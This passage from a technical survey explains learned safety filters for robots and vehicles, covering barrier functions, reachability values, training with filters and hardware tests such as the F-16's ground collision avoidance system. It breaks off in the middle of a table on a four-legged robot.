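where β is a class-K function that never exceeds its input. For the vehicle at 12 metres and 10 m/s, V is 2 metres. If β(V) = 0.9V, the next value must be at least 1.8 metres, which requires braking at about 4 m/s². The ordinary barrier condition with α = 1 gives the same answer, but calculating it requires the equations of motion and the gradient of V. The critic requires neither, and a trained disturbance policy can supply the worst d.

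*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies this idea to avoiding failures. In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extend it to tasks in which a robot must also reach a target and never leave it, a requirement they call strict reach-avoid-stay.

The filter learns two values. The stay value treats leaving the target as a failure, so it is non-negative exactly in the states from which the robot can remain safely in the target forever. The reach-avoid value uses those states as its goal and treats entering the target in any other state as a failure. For example, a vehicle that has to get within 2 metres of the wall may arrive there at no more than about 4.5 m/s.

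Oh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated four-legged robot, which had 36 state variables and had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. A learned disturbance policy pushed the robot with up to 30 newtons. The table shows the results of 1,000 episodes for each filter.

| What the filter preserves | No failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
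| Also reaching the far side | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Also staying safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The controller in all three cases was a walking policy that headed straight for the far side, so the jump came from the filter's corrections. The filter is much less modular than an ordinary one because an engineer has to retrain it whenever the target changes. In 1,000 simulated races between model cars, the same method averaged 9.6 lasting overtakes per race, compared with 1.0 for a filter that only avoided collisions. Both completed about 98% of races without a collision.

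Oh and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the filter keeps the task achievable from almost every state where it can be achieved. The proof doesn't guarantee that the robot completes the task, and it doesn't automatically extend to learned values. In simulation, the robot failed in about one episode in eight. A physical robot also made the jump, but Oh and colleagues don't report how many times it tried.

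### When no command is safe

A filter that searches for an acceptable command takes longer as the number of joints grows, and finds nothing if every command leads to failure. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train another network to output the corrected command directly. Its training minimises

|u - u_des|² + λ max{ 0, δ - Q(x, u) }

where δ is a safety margin and λ a large weight. If the desired command already meets the margin, the best output is that command. If no command meets it, the second term dominates and the network learns to choose roughly the command with the highest Q, which the critic predicts will do the least harm. The weight has to be large enough. In a simple task with the same dynamics as the braking example, reducing its maximum to a quarter lowered the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%.

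The main test used a simulated 29-joint humanoid that had to stay out of a protected area representing the space around a person. Falling over did not count as a failure. Zhang and colleagues ran each method 4,096 times.

| Filter | Safe while walking | Walking reward | Safe after a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% |
| Barrier filter, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% |
| Barrier filter, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% |
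| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% |

The barrier filter treated the humanoid as a body that moves at whatever velocity the filter commands. Even with this crude model, it came close to FAITH, and the difference of less than one percentage point after a push could be due to chance. FAITH's advantage is that it did well in both tasks with a single setting. With FAITH, when a push was too strong, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. In the episodes where every method failed, the robot's body entered the area slightly less deeply on average with FAITH than with the other filters.

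A physical humanoid responded in the same two ways, recovering from a light push and falling away from a row of boxes after a strong one. Zhang and colleagues call these trials qualitative and give no failure rates. They state that the controller has no formal guarantee because of the discount, the finite λ and learning errors.

### Where a learned value goes wrong

A low average error in a network's estimate of V is weak evidence that the filter is safe. Overestimating V by half a metre has no effect when the vehicle is 50 metres from the wall, but at the edge of the safe set, the same error makes the filter let the vehicle get within 9.5 metres of it at 10 m/s, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s.

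Errors at the edge are likely for several reasons. An actor that picks the command with the highest Q tends to pick commands whose Q is overestimated. A controller that keeps pushing towards danger repeatedly brings the machine back to the edge, where the machine may eventually reach a state for which the network's estimate is wrong. A filter that works well also keeps the machine out of dangerous states, so the critic gets little data about them.

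Zhang and colleagues reduced the shortage of data by letting the fallback policy control some of the training runs. Without those runs, the average share of safe runs in the simple braking task fell from 100% to 84%, and the results varied widely between repetitions.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* uses a network that learns a correction and, by design, can't output a negative one. The filter subtracts this correction from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle. For the vehicle, the correct value is v²/10. The result can't exceed the measured distance, so the filter never counts a collision with a detected obstacle as safe. It can still accept a state from which the vehicle can't stop, because the network may underestimate the correction.

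### Simulating the fallback at run time

A filter can test the learned fallback policy before accepting a command, instead of relying on the critic. It simulates one step of the proposed command, then the fallback policy, as shielding does with a fixed fallback. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac also calculate how far disturbances could push the machine from the simulated path, and check that this whole region contains no failures. A poor fallback then makes the filter reject more commands, but doesn't make it unsafe as long as the model and the disturbance bound are correct.

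In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) instead use the opponent from training, a learned disturbance policy, to filter a legged robot's commands. At every step, their filter simulates a game between the fallback and this opponent, and rejects the proposed command if the fallback would lose. They built the filter on a 36-variable model and tested it on two different four-legged robots, under tugging and on terrain that the model did not include.

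These checks require a model again, and it must be accurate and fast enough to run many steps ahead between two commands. A simulated game also covers only one opponent's behaviour. With the weak opponent from the braking example, the vehicle could stop from 10 m/s with room to spare at a gap of 12 metres, so the filter would accept that state even though the worst disturbance would cause a crash. The calculated region covers every disturbance within the bound, but it can be much larger than the set of states the machine could reach, which makes the filter more cautious.

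### Verifying the network before use

The designer can also measure the network's errors and shift its output to compensate. Kim and colleagues simulated their learned fallback policy from three million random starting states and compared the smallest margin in each run with the network's prediction. They used conformal prediction to compute a correction δ from these errors. Subtracting δ from every value lets the designer state that a random starting state counted as safe is safe with a chosen probability, which was between 98.5% and 99.5% in their tests.

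With this correction, no simulated run in the comparison that started in a state counted as safe ended in a collision. However, when the barrier filter was active, the share of runs in which the network misclassified a safe starting state as unsafe rose from zero to between 6.8% and 16%. Larger values of α needed larger corrections.

The probability applies to starting states drawn from the same distribution as the test states. A learned controller doesn't reach states at random, and it might spend much of its time in the small share where the network is wrong. The test runs also used the fallback policy alone, on a known model, so they don't cover errors in that model.

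Formal verification aims to check every state. A verification program divides the state space into boxes, bounds the network's output and slopes within each box, and checks that some allowed command satisfies the barrier condition everywhere in it. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the program divides the box further. A completed check proves that the condition holds, but only for the equations of motion the program uses. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does in a reachability grid.

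### Failures that cannot be written as a distance

Suppose a robot arm carries an open cup of coffee and must not spill it. The arm's joint angles don't describe the liquid's motion, and there is no obvious way to measure how close it is to spilling. A latent safety filter uses camera images instead. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and another, the world model, predicts how a given command will change this list. People mark which recorded images show a failure, and a classifier trained on these labels supplies the margin g. The same discounted equation can then produce a value that turns negative before the coffee spills, provided the recordings contain similar movements that led to spills.

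The world model can make wrong predictions with high confidence in situations missing from its training data, such as one with a taller cup. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) makes the filter also steer away from situations where the model's predictions are too uncertain. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* adds a learned opponent that acts on the latent state. It also ends imagined runs when they reach unfamiliar states and uses paired critics to counter overestimated values. These measures help only if the model can detect unfamiliar situations, and they may also block harmless ones.

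### Sharing a filter across controllers and robots

*One Filter to Deploy Them All* describes a learned filter that works with many different walking controllers on a four-legged robot. It takes laser distance readings and an estimate of the current disturbance as inputs, so it can adapt to new obstacles without retraining. Sharing a filter between different robots is harder, because the same hand movement can swing one robot's elbow into an obstacle but not another's.

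*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one critic and one fallback policy for several two-armed robots. A pretrained vision network describes the scene, and the filter represents each moving part of the arms separately, so it can handle arms with different numbers of joints. The study tested the filter in simulation on five robots and five tasks, training on four robots and holding out the fifth each time. The unfiltered controller ignored an obstacle placed in its path. The failure margin was still a distance, so the study doesn't test failures like spilling.

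| | No filter | Robots used in training | Held-out robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |
| Tasks completed | 32.2% | 23.7% | 29.4% |

The filter partly transferred to new robots but still allowed a collision in about half of the episodes. On one held-out robot, the Piper, collisions rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. The discount factor may be part of the problem. Tabbara and colleagues used γ = 0.9 with 25 commands a second, so anything more than one second ahead has a weight of only about 7%. They did not test other values. The full calculation also took 73 milliseconds per step, while a real robot running at 25 commands a second would need a new command every 40 milliseconds.

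### Filtering the output of language models

In principle, a filter could check the output of a language model in the same way. The state would be the conversation so far, and the command would be the next word or passage. The dynamics would add that text and then the user's reply, with the user as the disturbance. A classifier for harmful text would have to define the failure set, and the fallback policy could be a refusal. The failure set is probably the hardest part to specify, because the harm in a piece of text often depends on what the reader does with it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) applies the adversarial part of the idea by training an attacking and a defending language model together, each adapting to the other. This changes the defending model, whereas a safety filter would leave the model unchanged and check each output as the model produces it.

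## Training a controller with the filter in place

An engineer can add a safety filter to a controller after training, but the controller may then respond badly to the filter's corrections because it was trained without them. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) showed this on a small drone. With the filter active, a controller trained without it followed the reference path poorly, while one trained with it flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the path.

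### Adding the filter before or after training

Filtering only at deployment is the simplest option and keeps the controller and the filter independent of each other. Jun and Joa give a bound on how much performance this can cost:

J(filtered) ≥ J(unfiltered) - √2 γε√δ / (1 - γ)²

J is the expected total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. The number ε is the most that a single command can change this total, and δ limits how far the filter shifts the controller's distribution of commands. The bound is very loose for long tasks; for example, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows a loss of 1,400 times ε. If the controller draws its commands from a continuous distribution and the filter moves many of them to exactly the same value, δ is infinite and the bound gives no information.

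If the filter is also active during training, the controller can explore without crashing, so it can be trained on a physical machine. It also learns how the filtered machine behaves, but it may come to depend on the filter. Suppose the braking vehicle starts 12 metres from the wall and must reach it as quickly as possible without a collision. The fastest safe way is to accelerate fully for 6 metres, reaching about 7.7 m/s, and then brake fully, which takes 3.1 seconds in total. With a perfect filter, a controller that always commands +5 m/s² does almost exactly this, because the filter does all the braking. Without the filter, the same controller hits the wall at about 11 m/s.

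Filtering the commands prevents failures in training only if each run starts in a safe state. If a simulator picks gaps of up to 20 metres and speeds of up to 10 m/s at random, no command can prevent a failure in one start out of six. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues check each random starting state with a predictive filter and draw another if the filter finds no backup plan.

*Turning Safety into Competence* trains robots for a competitive game using the same filter that is used at deployment, so that the controller learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. Another option, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to include the filter's corrections in the training objective so that the controller learns to propose safe commands itself.

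### Replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides filters by what they do with unsafe commands. Replacement substitutes either the fallback policy's command or a random safe one, neither of which need resemble the original. Projection picks the safe command nearest to the original, as barrier and predictive filters usually do. Masking lets the controller choose only among safe commands.

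When the controller chooses from a list of actions, this is called a preemptive shield. For continuous commands, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the full range of commands to fit the safe range. The table shows the results for the vehicle at 10.5 metres and 10 m/s, where the controller outputs zero and the safe commands range from -5 to about -2.5 m/s².

| Method | Command executed |
|---|---|
| Replacement with the fallback | -5 m/s² |
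| Random replacement | Any value from -5 to -2.5 m/s², all equally likely |
| Projection | -2.5 m/s² |
| Masking | -3.75 m/s² |

Krasowski and colleagues' version of masking assumes that both ranges have the same centre. The ranges here have different centres, but the formula still gives a safe command.

The methods also differ in which commands the controller explores. Early in training, its outputs may be spread evenly from -5 to +5. Projection then changes three-quarters of them to exactly -2.5, and replacement with the fallback changes the same three-quarters to -5. Random replacement and masking spread the executed commands evenly over the safe range, from -5 to -2.5.

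### Which command the algorithm should record

After each step, a reinforcement learning algorithm stores the state, the command, the reward and the next state. When the filter has changed the command, the designer has to decide which one to store. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options:

- the proposed command
- the proposed command, with a penalty subtracted from the reward
- the executed command
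- two records, one with the proposed command and the penalty, the other with the executed command

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic, the network that estimates future reward, on the executed command, because otherwise the critic credits outcomes to commands that the machine never carried out. Recording the proposed command is also consistent if the designer treats the filter as part of the environment. In the example above, proposing zero does lead to braking at 2.5 m/s², as long as the filter stays the same. A record of the executed command remains valid even if the filter changes, because it describes the machine itself.

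Which command to store also depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn only from commands drawn from the current policy, but the filter may choose a command that the policy would almost never pick. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore store the proposed command for these algorithms. Off-policy algorithms can learn from other policies' data, so they can use either command.

The penalty that worked best for Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues was the squared size of the filter's correction. In principle, this penalty doesn't change the best achievable behaviour, because a controller can avoid it by proposing the filter's output directly. But a controller that explores by adding random noise to its commands is often penalised near the edge of the safe set, so it can learn to stay away from the edge even when the task requires going there.

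### The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, three for continuous actions and two for discrete actions, and trained each configuration with ten random seeds.

None of the filtered controllers broke a safety limit, while the unfiltered ones still did after training converged. On the drone, random replacement earned the highest reward on average and intervened less often than projection. Masking worked well on the pendulum, but its results on the drone were mixed. The filtered controllers learned about as fast as the unfiltered ones, or faster.

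Adding the penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate for both replacement and projection, and the reward was higher than the average without a filter. Recording the executed command helped projection but harmed replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement changes the command more, so the executed command is less likely to be one the policy would choose. They recommend using the penalty where possible, and recording the executed command only with off-policy algorithms.

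Small rounding errors also made the projection's optimisation problem infeasible, so the filter needed a fallback. Projecting several unsafe commands in a row left very few safe commands for the next step, because each correction moved the system to the edge of the safe set.

Krasowski and colleagues computed one safe set in advance and used it for all the methods. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the hardest part of building a filter, which is computing that set. The two tasks also favour the penalty, because the controller has to hold a state well inside the safe set. Staying away from the edge doesn't worsen its performance, as it would for the vehicle that has to reach the wall quickly.

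### When filtering costs no performance

Hsu and colleagues had already shown that the best controller acting through a perfect filter performs as well as the best safe controller. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, extend this result to the learning process. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the algorithm trains on a machine that turns every unsafe command into a safe one. Their theorem has three parts:

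- The machine never fails during training, whatever the algorithm tries.
- An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one.
- If the resulting controller is within ε of the best possible total reward on the filtered machine, then the controller and filter together are within ε of the best safe controller.

The theorem requires every training run to start in the maximal safe set. The dynamics and the reward must not change over time, and the reward must be bounded. The filter must be perfect, and its output must depend only on the current state and command. Convergence also requires the algorithm's own conditions, such as sufficient exploration.

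The main step of the proof compares two equations. Write φ(x, u) for the filter's output when the controller proposes u in state x. The best total reward on the filtered machine satisfies

V(x) = max over all commands u of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ E[V(x')] }

where r is the reward, x' is the next state after the machine carries out φ(x, u), and E is the average over chance. A perfect filter never outputs an unsafe command, and it outputs every safe command that the controller proposes. As u runs through all commands, φ(x, u) therefore runs through exactly the safe ones, and the equation becomes

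V(x) = max over safe commands u of { r(x, u) + γ E[V(x')] }

This is the equation for the best safe controller. The discount γ makes both equations contractions, so each has only one solution, and the two solutions are the same.

As an extreme example, the controller that always commands +5 has learned nothing about braking, yet with a perfect filter it is almost as fast as any safe controller can be.

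### When the filter is too cautious or wrong

Most of the argument still holds if the filter is safe but too cautious. Training then aims for the best behaviour among the commands the filter can output. If the filter uses the smaller safe set s ≥ v²/8, the vehicle has to start braking earlier, at about 7.3 m/s, and needs 3.3 seconds to reach the wall instead of 3.1. This delay is small, but a filter that never lets the vehicle leave its starting point would make the task impossible.

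The first part of the theorem no longer holds if the filter accepts unsafe commands. Training can make the consequences worse, because a controller that learns to use the whole safe set leaves no margin for errors in that set. Suppose the filter is designed for 5 m/s² of braking but a wet road allows only 4. With the controller that always commands +5, every stop begins at the last possible moment, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s. A controller that had learned to brake early might have stopped in time.

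The theorem also doesn't directly cover filters that rely on stored information, such as one that follows its last valid plan when the solver fails, because the same command in the same state can then have different results. The designer could restore the assumption by adding the stored plan to the state. Filters that learn alongside the controller are another exception. Zhang and colleagues train their humanoid's controller through such a filter, using only the task reward. They keep the filter fixed during each controller update, but it changes between updates. They use the theorem only to justify the design, not as a guarantee.

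### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a small two-wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for driving faster along a circle inside a square wall.

The robot's sensors supplied 72 readings in one task and 40 in the other, far too many to compute a value function on a grid, so the filters used a learned value function and a learned fallback policy. The value-based filter checked the learned value. The rollout-based filter simulated the fallback policy for up to 100 steps, as in Bastani's shielding. Its terminal set consisted of states in which the robot is nearly stationary, since a stationary robot is safe in both tasks.

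With five random seeds per task, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations during training. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter: soft actor-critic (SAC), which ended a run after a violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations.

In the Goal task, the filtered controllers earned about as much reward as SAC. In the Circle task, the controller with the rollout-based filter learned faster than all the others and earned the most reward. The filter probably helped by keeping the robot from wasting training time on unsafe driving, which the Circle task encourages by rewarding speed. It can't have raised the best achievable reward, because a filter only removes options. CPO earned less within the same number of training steps, but its networks were also smaller, with 64 neurons per layer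 instead of 256.

The count of zero violations covers only the task controller's training, which took 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle. Before that, Oh and colleagues trained the fallback for two million steps. The rollout-based filter predicted the robot's motion with a simulator, and the robot was itself simulated, so the tests provide little evidence of how a filter would perform with an inaccurate model. For the value-based filter, the researchers tried several switching thresholds and kept the one with the best combination of reward and safety.

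### Different proposals with the same result

By the theorem, the best controller on the filtered machine is also the best safe controller, but an algorithm may fail to find it. Many algorithms improve a controller by following the slope of the critic's estimate, and projection can make this slope zero. At 10.5 metres and 10 m/s, the filter replaces every proposed acceleration between -2.5 and +5 m/s² with -2.5 m/s². These proposals all produce the same reward, so a controller that proposes zero gets no signal to brake harder, even if braking at 4 m/s² would be better for the task.

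*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and compares two places to put the filter. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic evaluates proposed commands and should learn that aliased commands have the same value. If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed commands, and the algorithm differentiates through the projection to find how a change in the proposed command would affect the executed one. For the vehicle, this derivative is zero for every unsafe proposal. With several actuators, it is zero only in the direction perpendicular to the edge of the safe range, but in more directions at a corner where several constraints meet.

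Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same best achievable reward, and that they produce identical updates for algorithms that use random policies and a critic that depends only on the state. For algorithms with deterministic policies, they found that putting the filter in the policy is worse, because the derivative of the projection is always exactly zero in the direction the projection removes. The slope of a critic's estimate is never exactly zero, and the errors in that estimate can help the controller get unstuck.

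They tested three remedies:

- With the filter in the environment, they subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the squared correction. If the controller proposes zero and the filter outputs -2.5, a smaller penalty for proposing -1 shows the controller which way to move.
- With the filter in the policy, they added the squared correction at each step directly to the policy's training loss. This can move proposals to the edge of the safe range but not into its interior.
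- Also with the filter in the policy, they trained a second critic to predict all future penalties. This can move proposals into the interior, because it takes into account that a command on the edge often leads to more corrections later.

The table gives the average reward of TD3, a deterministic algorithm, over seven training runs, with ten random seeds for evaluation. Values closer to zero are better. The navigation task had obstacles between the start and the goal, and the energy task involved a building's battery and heat pump.

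| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With added loss | With second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | -11.5 | -13.2 | -10.5 | -8.1 | -7.5 |
| Drone | -49.4 | -42.8 | -66.3 | -49.3 | -44.3 |
| Navigation | -34.2 | -32.7 | -51.3 | -26.1 | -31.0 |
| Building energy | -16.1 | -18.7 | -26.5 | -13.6 | -12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse in three of the four tasks. With the better of its two remedies, an added loss or a second critic, it matched or beat the penalised version of the other arrangement in every task. The added loss did best in navigation, where the best safe command usually lies on the edge of the safe range, and the second critic did better in the other tasks.

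These figures overstate the remedies' benefit, because each uses whichever of four weights gave the best final results. A poorly chosen weight can greatly reduce the reward. On the pendulum, raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 2 lowered the reward from -13.2 to -45.5. In navigation with A2C, an algorithm that uses random policies, every penalty weight reduced the reward, from -19.5 with no penalty to -56.1 with the largest. The filter also intervened 100 times per episode instead of 57, although the penalty was meant to prevent interventions. The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues could not have revealed this problem, because its two tasks both involve balancing.

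Putting the filter in the policy also made training 3.6 to 12.5 times slower, because the algorithm has to differentiate through an optimisation problem at every update. Markgraf and colleagues consider putting the filter in the environment, without a penalty, a strong starting point, especially when a suitable penalty weight is hard to find.

### Training with a filter and running without one

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter in training so that the controller can later work without it. The barrier filter corrects each command with a closed-form formula, which is fast enough to run in thousands of parallel simulations. The reward also includes a penalty that grows with how far the proposed command violates the barrier condition and how much the filter changes it.

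They trained controllers to steer a simulated robot to a goal among obstacles, then tested each one in 1,000 random layouts. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal.

| Used in training | With filter at run time | Without filter at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

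The controller trained only with the filter came to depend on it, and without the filter it did worse than a controller that had never had one. Almost all the safe behavior that remained without the filter came from the penalty. Training with both the filter and the penalty improved the result by less than one percentage point over the penalty alone, which could be due to chance. With random disturbances added to the robot's motion, the gap grew to about four points (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter also prevented collisions during training, which the penalty alone did not.

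Even the best controller failed in 7.3% of layouts without the run-time filter, compared with 1.0% with it. The controller had learned to act cautiously, but the filter's guarantee did not apply because the filter no longer checked its commands.

Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid, the Unitree G1, and ran it without a filter. It located obstacles with a depth camera and walked around them even when its velocity command pointed straight at one. It also climbed stairs using only measurements of its own joints and motion. For this task, the barrier function measured the distance from the moving foot to the vertical face of the next step. On steps 30 centimetres high, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when its controller had been trained without the filter and penalty, but climbed up and down when it had been trained with both.

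These trials show that caution learned in simulation can carry over to a physical robot, but not how reliably, because Yang and colleagues report neither the number of attempts nor a failure rate and didn't run the same humanoid with the filter active for comparison. They leave out the run-time filter mainly because noisy state estimates make it hard to use on a real robot. But the same noise reaches the controller, which has no error bound or fallback policy to deal with it.

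## Results on robots and vehicles

A filter that works in simulation can fail on hardware because of real friction, sensor noise and delays. Researchers have tested filters on model cars, drones, a fighter jet and four-legged robots, often in only a few dozen trials. To judge these tests, we need to know what issued the commands, how many trials there were, how many ended in a violation, how often the filter intervened and how its corrections affected the task. Most papers leave out at least one of these, usually the intervention rate.

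### Model cars

In 2021, Tearle and colleagues tested their predictive filter on a 1:28-scale radio-controlled car. The track was 80 centimetres wide, and a motion-capture system measured the car's position. They defined a violation as a front corner of the car crossing the edge of the track.

A person drove first, using a joystick. During normal driving, the executed commands stayed close to the driver's. The driver then deliberately failed to steer round bends and swerved towards the wall. The filter corrected both the steering and the throttle, and the car stayed on the track.

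Then the car was driven by a neural network that had learned in rounds by imitating an expert, a predictive racing controller. In each round, the network drove the real car, and the researchers computed what the expert would have done in every state the car had visited and retrained the network on the enlarged set of examples. Because they computed the expert's commands after the drive, they could give the expert a longer planning horizon than it can handle in real time.

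This method requires the network to drive before it can drive well, which would normally cause crashes. In the first round, the network struggled to follow the racing line without cutting corners, and the filter made several large corrections. By the fifth round, the filter made almost none, and the car's path was closer to the expert's.

Tearle and colleagues don't report the number of runs, an intervention rate or results without the filter. The fall in corrections shows that the network improved, but gives little information about the filter's quality. The filter also treated the track's edge as a soft constraint, which it could violate for a penalty, so the proof alone didn't guarantee that the car would stay on the track.

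Tests on a full-size vehicle can reveal errors that tests on a model car do not. The brakes revealed such errors in Alan and colleagues' truck trials. Jun and Joa ran their parking tests only in simulation.

### Drones that learned in flight

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, let drones learn to fly with a reachability filter. An onboard controller stabilised the drone's sideways motion, so the filter and the learned controller handled only vertical motion. The model had two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, like the braking vehicle's gap and speed. The drone had to avoid the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres.

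In the first experiment, the drone started in mid-air with all the learned controller's weights at zero, so it went into free fall. At the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and stopped the drone just above the floor. For a while, control passed rapidly back and forth between the filter and the learned controller. After about 40 seconds, the learned controller could make the drone climb. After 60 seconds, it roughly followed a path that alternated between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres. By then the filter intervened only during the steep descents, and the drone did not hit the floor at any point in the experiment.

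The filter also slowed learning because the algorithm was on-policy and could learn little from the periods when the filter controlled the drone.

In the second experiment, the software updated the safe set during the flight. The filter began with a disturbance bound of 1.5 m/s². After 10 seconds, the software estimated a new bound from the flight data and took about two seconds to recompute the safe set. The new bound was too small, which made the new set too large. But the software kept comparing measured disturbances with the bound, and when they came close to it, the filter took over and kept the drone away from the ground. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size, and with it these extra interventions stopped.

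This check also kept the drone away from the fan in the experiment that Wabersich and colleagues describe. The fan stood on the floor, so its effect was strongest when the drone flew low, and without the check the drone repeatedly hit the ground. Fisac and colleagues show one flight for each condition and don't report an intervention rate.

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, used drones to imitate spacecraft. A network trained by reinforcement learning, without a filter, had to inspect 99 points on a satellite while using little fuel. In the trials, a barrier filter enforced six constraints at once. One was the stopping-distance rule from the braking example, but with a deceleration of 0.078 m/s², at which a spacecraft needs 6.4 metres to stop from 1 m/s.

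In one experiment, the filter intervened so often that the network left some points uninspected. Training with the filter active might have helped, as it did for the drone of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. The drones in the inspection trials followed scaled-down spacecraft paths, and a second filter, based on the drones' own dynamics, kept them from hitting the walls or each other. The trials therefore don't show that the spacecraft filter alone could have prevented a drone crash.

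### Overriding fighter pilots

The F-16 fighter jet has a filter that overrides human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in 2014. *Point of Recovery*, an article by Shapiro for the US Air Force's magazine, describes how the system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and then returns control. In the terms used for other filters, Auto GCAS is a switching filter with one fixed fallback.

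The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The last two can conflict because the system's predictions are imperfect, and the designers chose to risk failing to prevent some crashes rather than disturb pilots who fly low on purpose.

In tests that ended in 2010, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system performed 1,670 recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. By 2016, the Air Force had installed it on more than 600 F-16s. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the jet fell from over 15,800 feet to under 4,400 feet within seconds. The system rolled the jet upright and pulled it into a climb.

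The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, so the difference may only reflect when each organisation last updated its count. The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 fatalities occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

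Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Popular Science describes two cases from 2020 in which the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots had lost consciousness, but they regained it during the automatic climb and helped recover the aircraft. The Air Force Safety Center nevertheless credits the system with saving their lives.

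We also can't calculate a failure rate from the number of saves alone, because we would need to know how often an F-16 with the system was heading for the ground, including the times it still crashed. The Air Force had halted the programme in the 1990s. When Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed it in 2003, he found the earlier accident study unusable because it too "did not have denominators". After adding flying hours, he found that most deaths in fighter aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated.

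Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual filter on the VISTA, a modified F-16. Their filter uses a backup control barrier function, with a manoeuvre such as returning to level flight as the backup. It mixes the pilot's command with the manoeuvre's command:

output = (1 - λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ on the backup command rises from 0 to 1 as the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe set. If the braking vehicle's controller commands +1 m/s² and the backup commands -5 m/s², a λ of 0.5 gives -2 m/s². Mixing the commands avoids the computationally intensive gradient that such a barrier function usually requires, but the mixed command isn't necessarily the safe command nearest to the pilot's.

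The tests covered 14 scenarios over five flights. The pilot tried to exceed limits on g-force and altitude and to cross a virtual boundary called a geofence. The filter enforced the limits in every scenario. Singletary and colleagues know of no earlier flight of a full-size fixed-wing aircraft with a control barrier function.

A person issued the commands in all 14 scenarios, so the flights don't show how the filter would work with a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested the filter with a learned controller only in simulation, with a model of the VISTA heading towards another aircraft. Learned controllers have also flown the real VISTA. Edwards Air Force Base describes a programme of 21 test flights that included mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each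 other.

### One filter for several walking controllers

The most informative trials on legged robots are in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, which tested the same controllers with and without a filter. The filter models the robot as a simple car whose state is its 2D position and heading. The researchers computed the safety value function on a grid for 1,000 random obstacle layouts, then trained a network to predict it from laser distance readings. As the robot walks, the software compares the robot's movement over the past two seconds with the model's prediction and derives a disturbance bound from the difference.

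The robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, had to cross a maze of walls and round obstacles. In a second version of the maze, an oil-soaked tarpaulin made the floor slippery in front of the first obstacle. The table gives the number of collisions in ten runs.

| Controller | Normal floor, no filter | Normal floor, filter | Slippery floor, no filter | Slippery floor, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
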